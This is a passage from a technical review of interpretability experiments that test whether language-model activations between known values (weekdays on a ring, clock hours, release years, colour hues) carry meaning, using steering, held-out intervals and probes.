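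Gupta and colleagues used a steering experiment to test whether the small shifts in the plane matter. Their prompts stopped where an hour would come next, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and computed the average predicted hour. If position on the ring encoded time, moving halfway to the next day should change the prediction by about 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes).

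For comparison, the researchers took the average difference between "late" and "early" phrases, removed the part that runs along the ring, and scaled it to the same length. This vector moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. It should work better because it comes from phrases about time, but its effect still shows that a change of this size at the weekday token can affect the predicted hour.

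### Uncertain days and natural text

Points between weekdays might instead represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the frequencies of the two days in five steps from "always/never" to "never/always". They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop. As the two frequencies became more equal, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring. For days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while its angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once a sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

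This also rules out a simple average of the two days' vectors, which would lie halfway between the spokes. Five other sets of sentences, including some with stated odds and percentages, gave similar results.

The test is weakest for neighbouring days, where the arcs would be most useful. A point between Monday and Thursday on the ring is close to Tuesday or Wednesday, so it would be a poor way to represent uncertainty between those two days. The arc is a natural place to represent uncertainty only when the days are neighbours, and for those days the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

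Finally, the researchers checked whether anything in ordinary text produced activations on the arcs between weekdays. They analysed 32,799 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, typically lying 0.65 ring radii from their average, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. The researchers then replaced the final word of every excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the mean of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23, so most of it had come from contexts that shift all seven days together.

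Subtracting this mean wouldn't hide movement around the ring, because rotating seven evenly spaced points doesn't change their mean. The plot is better evidence than the scatter that the arcs are empty, because the plotted activations form seven separate clusters. The scatter of 0.23 isn't enough by itself, because it would be only about 0.26 if each day's activations were spread evenly along the ring, halfway to both neighbours. For round clusters, a scatter of 0.23 means that the angles typically vary by about 9°, roughly a third of the distance to the midpoint between two days. A histogram of the angles would show how empty the gaps are.

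The choice of excerpts also limits the search. Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect "night" in "Monday night". Because the excerpts end in a weekday, the search leaves out other words for times, such as "weekend". Some points between the known values may therefore have natural inputs that this search couldn't find.

### How far the earlier claims survive

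Engels and colleagues observed that early and late times shift the weekday representation, and at least the direction of those shifts holds up. Their interpretation, that the circle represents continuous time between the days, is now doubtful because the shifts are small, words about the weather cause similar ones, and moving along the circle doesn't change the predicted hour. But the detailed measurements come from Llama, so repeating them in Mistral would be a fairer test of the original claim.

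The smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found could occur even if the points between the days meant nothing. After layer 28 of 32, the model does little more than turn the activation into logits. Suppose Monday's logit minus Tuesday's falls evenly from 4 to −4 along the path from Monday to Tuesday, and no other word matters. Monday's probability is then 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along and 50% in the middle. Any two vectors with the same logits at the ends of the path would give the same smooth change.

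If many layers follow and amplify the difference tenfold, Monday still has a probability of 98% at 45% of the way but only 2% at 55%, so the same path now produces a step. This matches the results Gupta and colleagues got when they repeated the experiment with weekday questions like those of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth response.

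Steering along a curve through the averages for the seven days would give more natural outputs than steering along a straight line, even if the points between those averages meant nothing. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the straight line misses.

Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. They also note that it is unclear what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between the days might be specific to the spline, since a different curve through the same averages would pass through different points. They reject the view that every point on the circle has a meaning, but not the circle itself. The experiments on clock time are the strongest evidence against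 this view, because they test for specific intermediate values and don't find them on the ring.

### Predicting an interval that the fit never saw

For concepts with more values, a researcher can test the interpolation by fitting the manifold and choosing all penalties without inputs from an interval, say 1970 to 1980. The researcher then compares the curve in that gap with the average activations of the held-out works. Only the roughness penalty determines the fitted features inside the gap, so the comparison directly tests the penalty's interpolation. Splitting the held-out works in half gives an error estimate that noise in the averages doesn't inflate.

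The error needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a straight line across the gap. Suppose each year's representation is the previous year's plus an independent random step with a mean squared length of q. For a gap of L years, the straight line is then the best possible prediction, and its expected squared error in the middle is

qL/4.

If the years lie on a smooth arc of radius R, with neighbouring years one unit apart, a straight line across a gap of width L misses the middle year by about L²/(8R). Doubling L multiplies the squared error by 16 for the arc, but only doubles it for the random walk. A spline should be clearly more accurate than the line on the arc, but has no advantage on the random walk. Testing several gap widths can therefore show whether the smoothness comes from the network.

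Predicting a held-out value doesn't show that every point between the known values has a meaning. A spline through six weekdays might predict the seventh quite well because the days are evenly arranged. The researcher also has to find inputs whose concept values fall between the known ones, and check individual activations as well as averages. If a network had only two states, one for the 1960s and one for the 1970s, and assigned works from around 1970 to one or the other, the yearly averages would still move gradually between the states, even though each individual activation would be at one of the two.

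A complete test steers at both an early and a late layer. If the output changes abruptly when steering at the early layer, the representation may be discrete, or later layers may need only categories. A smooth change when steering at the late layer may come from the output alone. The most informative comparison is with a real input. If a point on the curve represents mid-1974, inserting it should affect the output in the same way as a work from mid-1974 does.

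### Release years

Modell's release-date data have far fewer gaps than the weekday data. They contain about 420 works per year, with dates given as decimal years, so the averages constrain the spline almost everywhere. This leaves open whether individual titles occupy intermediate positions or jump between a few states.

To find out, one could project works from 1970 onto the line between the averages for 1965 and 1975. Two equally common states produce two peaks only if they are separated by more than two standard deviations of the noise. If they are closer, the mixture still adds a quarter of the squared distance between them to the variance. Variance that rises around the turn of each decade, but not in the middle, would suggest that the network has a separate state for each decade.

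Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes rather than a fitted curve, also ran block tests on periods other than decades. In Llama-2-7b, withholding a whole century raised the proximity error for historical figures only from 0.129 to 0.133, and withholding a year of news headlines raised it from 0.258 to 0.264. Like the earlier result for decades, these small increases count against the idea that the model has a separate, unrelated direction for each period.

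The probes did worse on places. Withholding a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170, and withholding a New York borough raised it from 0.331 to 0.473, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call their block test results weak evidence that the probes find features the model has learned. They conjecture that the model represents each place or date as a combination of its nearest reference points, at several levels of detail. Points between the reference points would then mean something, but a probe might fail if the held-out block contained a reference point.

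An experiment could steer at layer 8, where Modell's interventions worked well, in three-month steps at the curve's natural scale. Llama 2 writes years one digit at a time, which could create a jump in the response at 1980 whatever the representation looks like. It would therefore help to measure the response in sentences that don't ask for the year, as in the weekday study.

### Position and colour

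The car in Wurgaft and colleagues' simulation has a continuous position. In the decoded images, it moves smoothly uphill between positions −0.4 and 0.4, as the continuous manifold assumption predicts. But the researchers fitted the spline through average activations for bins that covered the whole range, so there was no gap to interpolate across. Leaving the positions from −0.1 to 0.1 out of the fit would be an easy test to add.

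For colour, natural inputs exist for every hue. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed average activations for 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel, in three models that process images and text. The averages formed a closed, continuous curve, but hues that people call green were bunched together. The researchers suggest that colour words may cause the bunching, though they leave open whether it arises from the language model. The wheel could also contribute, because it spaces hues by formula and not by how different they look.

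de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, changed an image from yellow through orange to red in 11 steps and found the model's visual activations consistent with a continuous path. They did the same with a line that grew into a square and a standing man who rotated until he lay down. This is a small study based on plots, and a neural network is itself a continuous function of the pixels, so a gradual change in the image can't produce a truly broken path. Only uneven spacing along the path could reveal separate states, and 11 points give a rough picture of it.

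The distances between hues are also related to the models' behaviour. Savietto and colleagues asked models which of several coloured squares was most similar to another colour. The models' confidence correlated more strongly with similarity between activations (0.78–0.84) than with similarity on the colour wheel (0.60–0.66). This suggests that the uneven spacing of the hues matters for behaviour, but the experiment did not intervene on the activations.

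The colour interventions switched between six named colours, with success rates of 85–96% on photographs when they used vectors based on averages. None of these studies combined held-out intervals, natural inputs and steering at different layers for a continuous concept. An experiment on colour could do this by fitting the curve without the hues from 150° to 190°, inserting the curve's point for 170° at an early and a late layer, and comparing the network's responses with its responses to an image of that hue.
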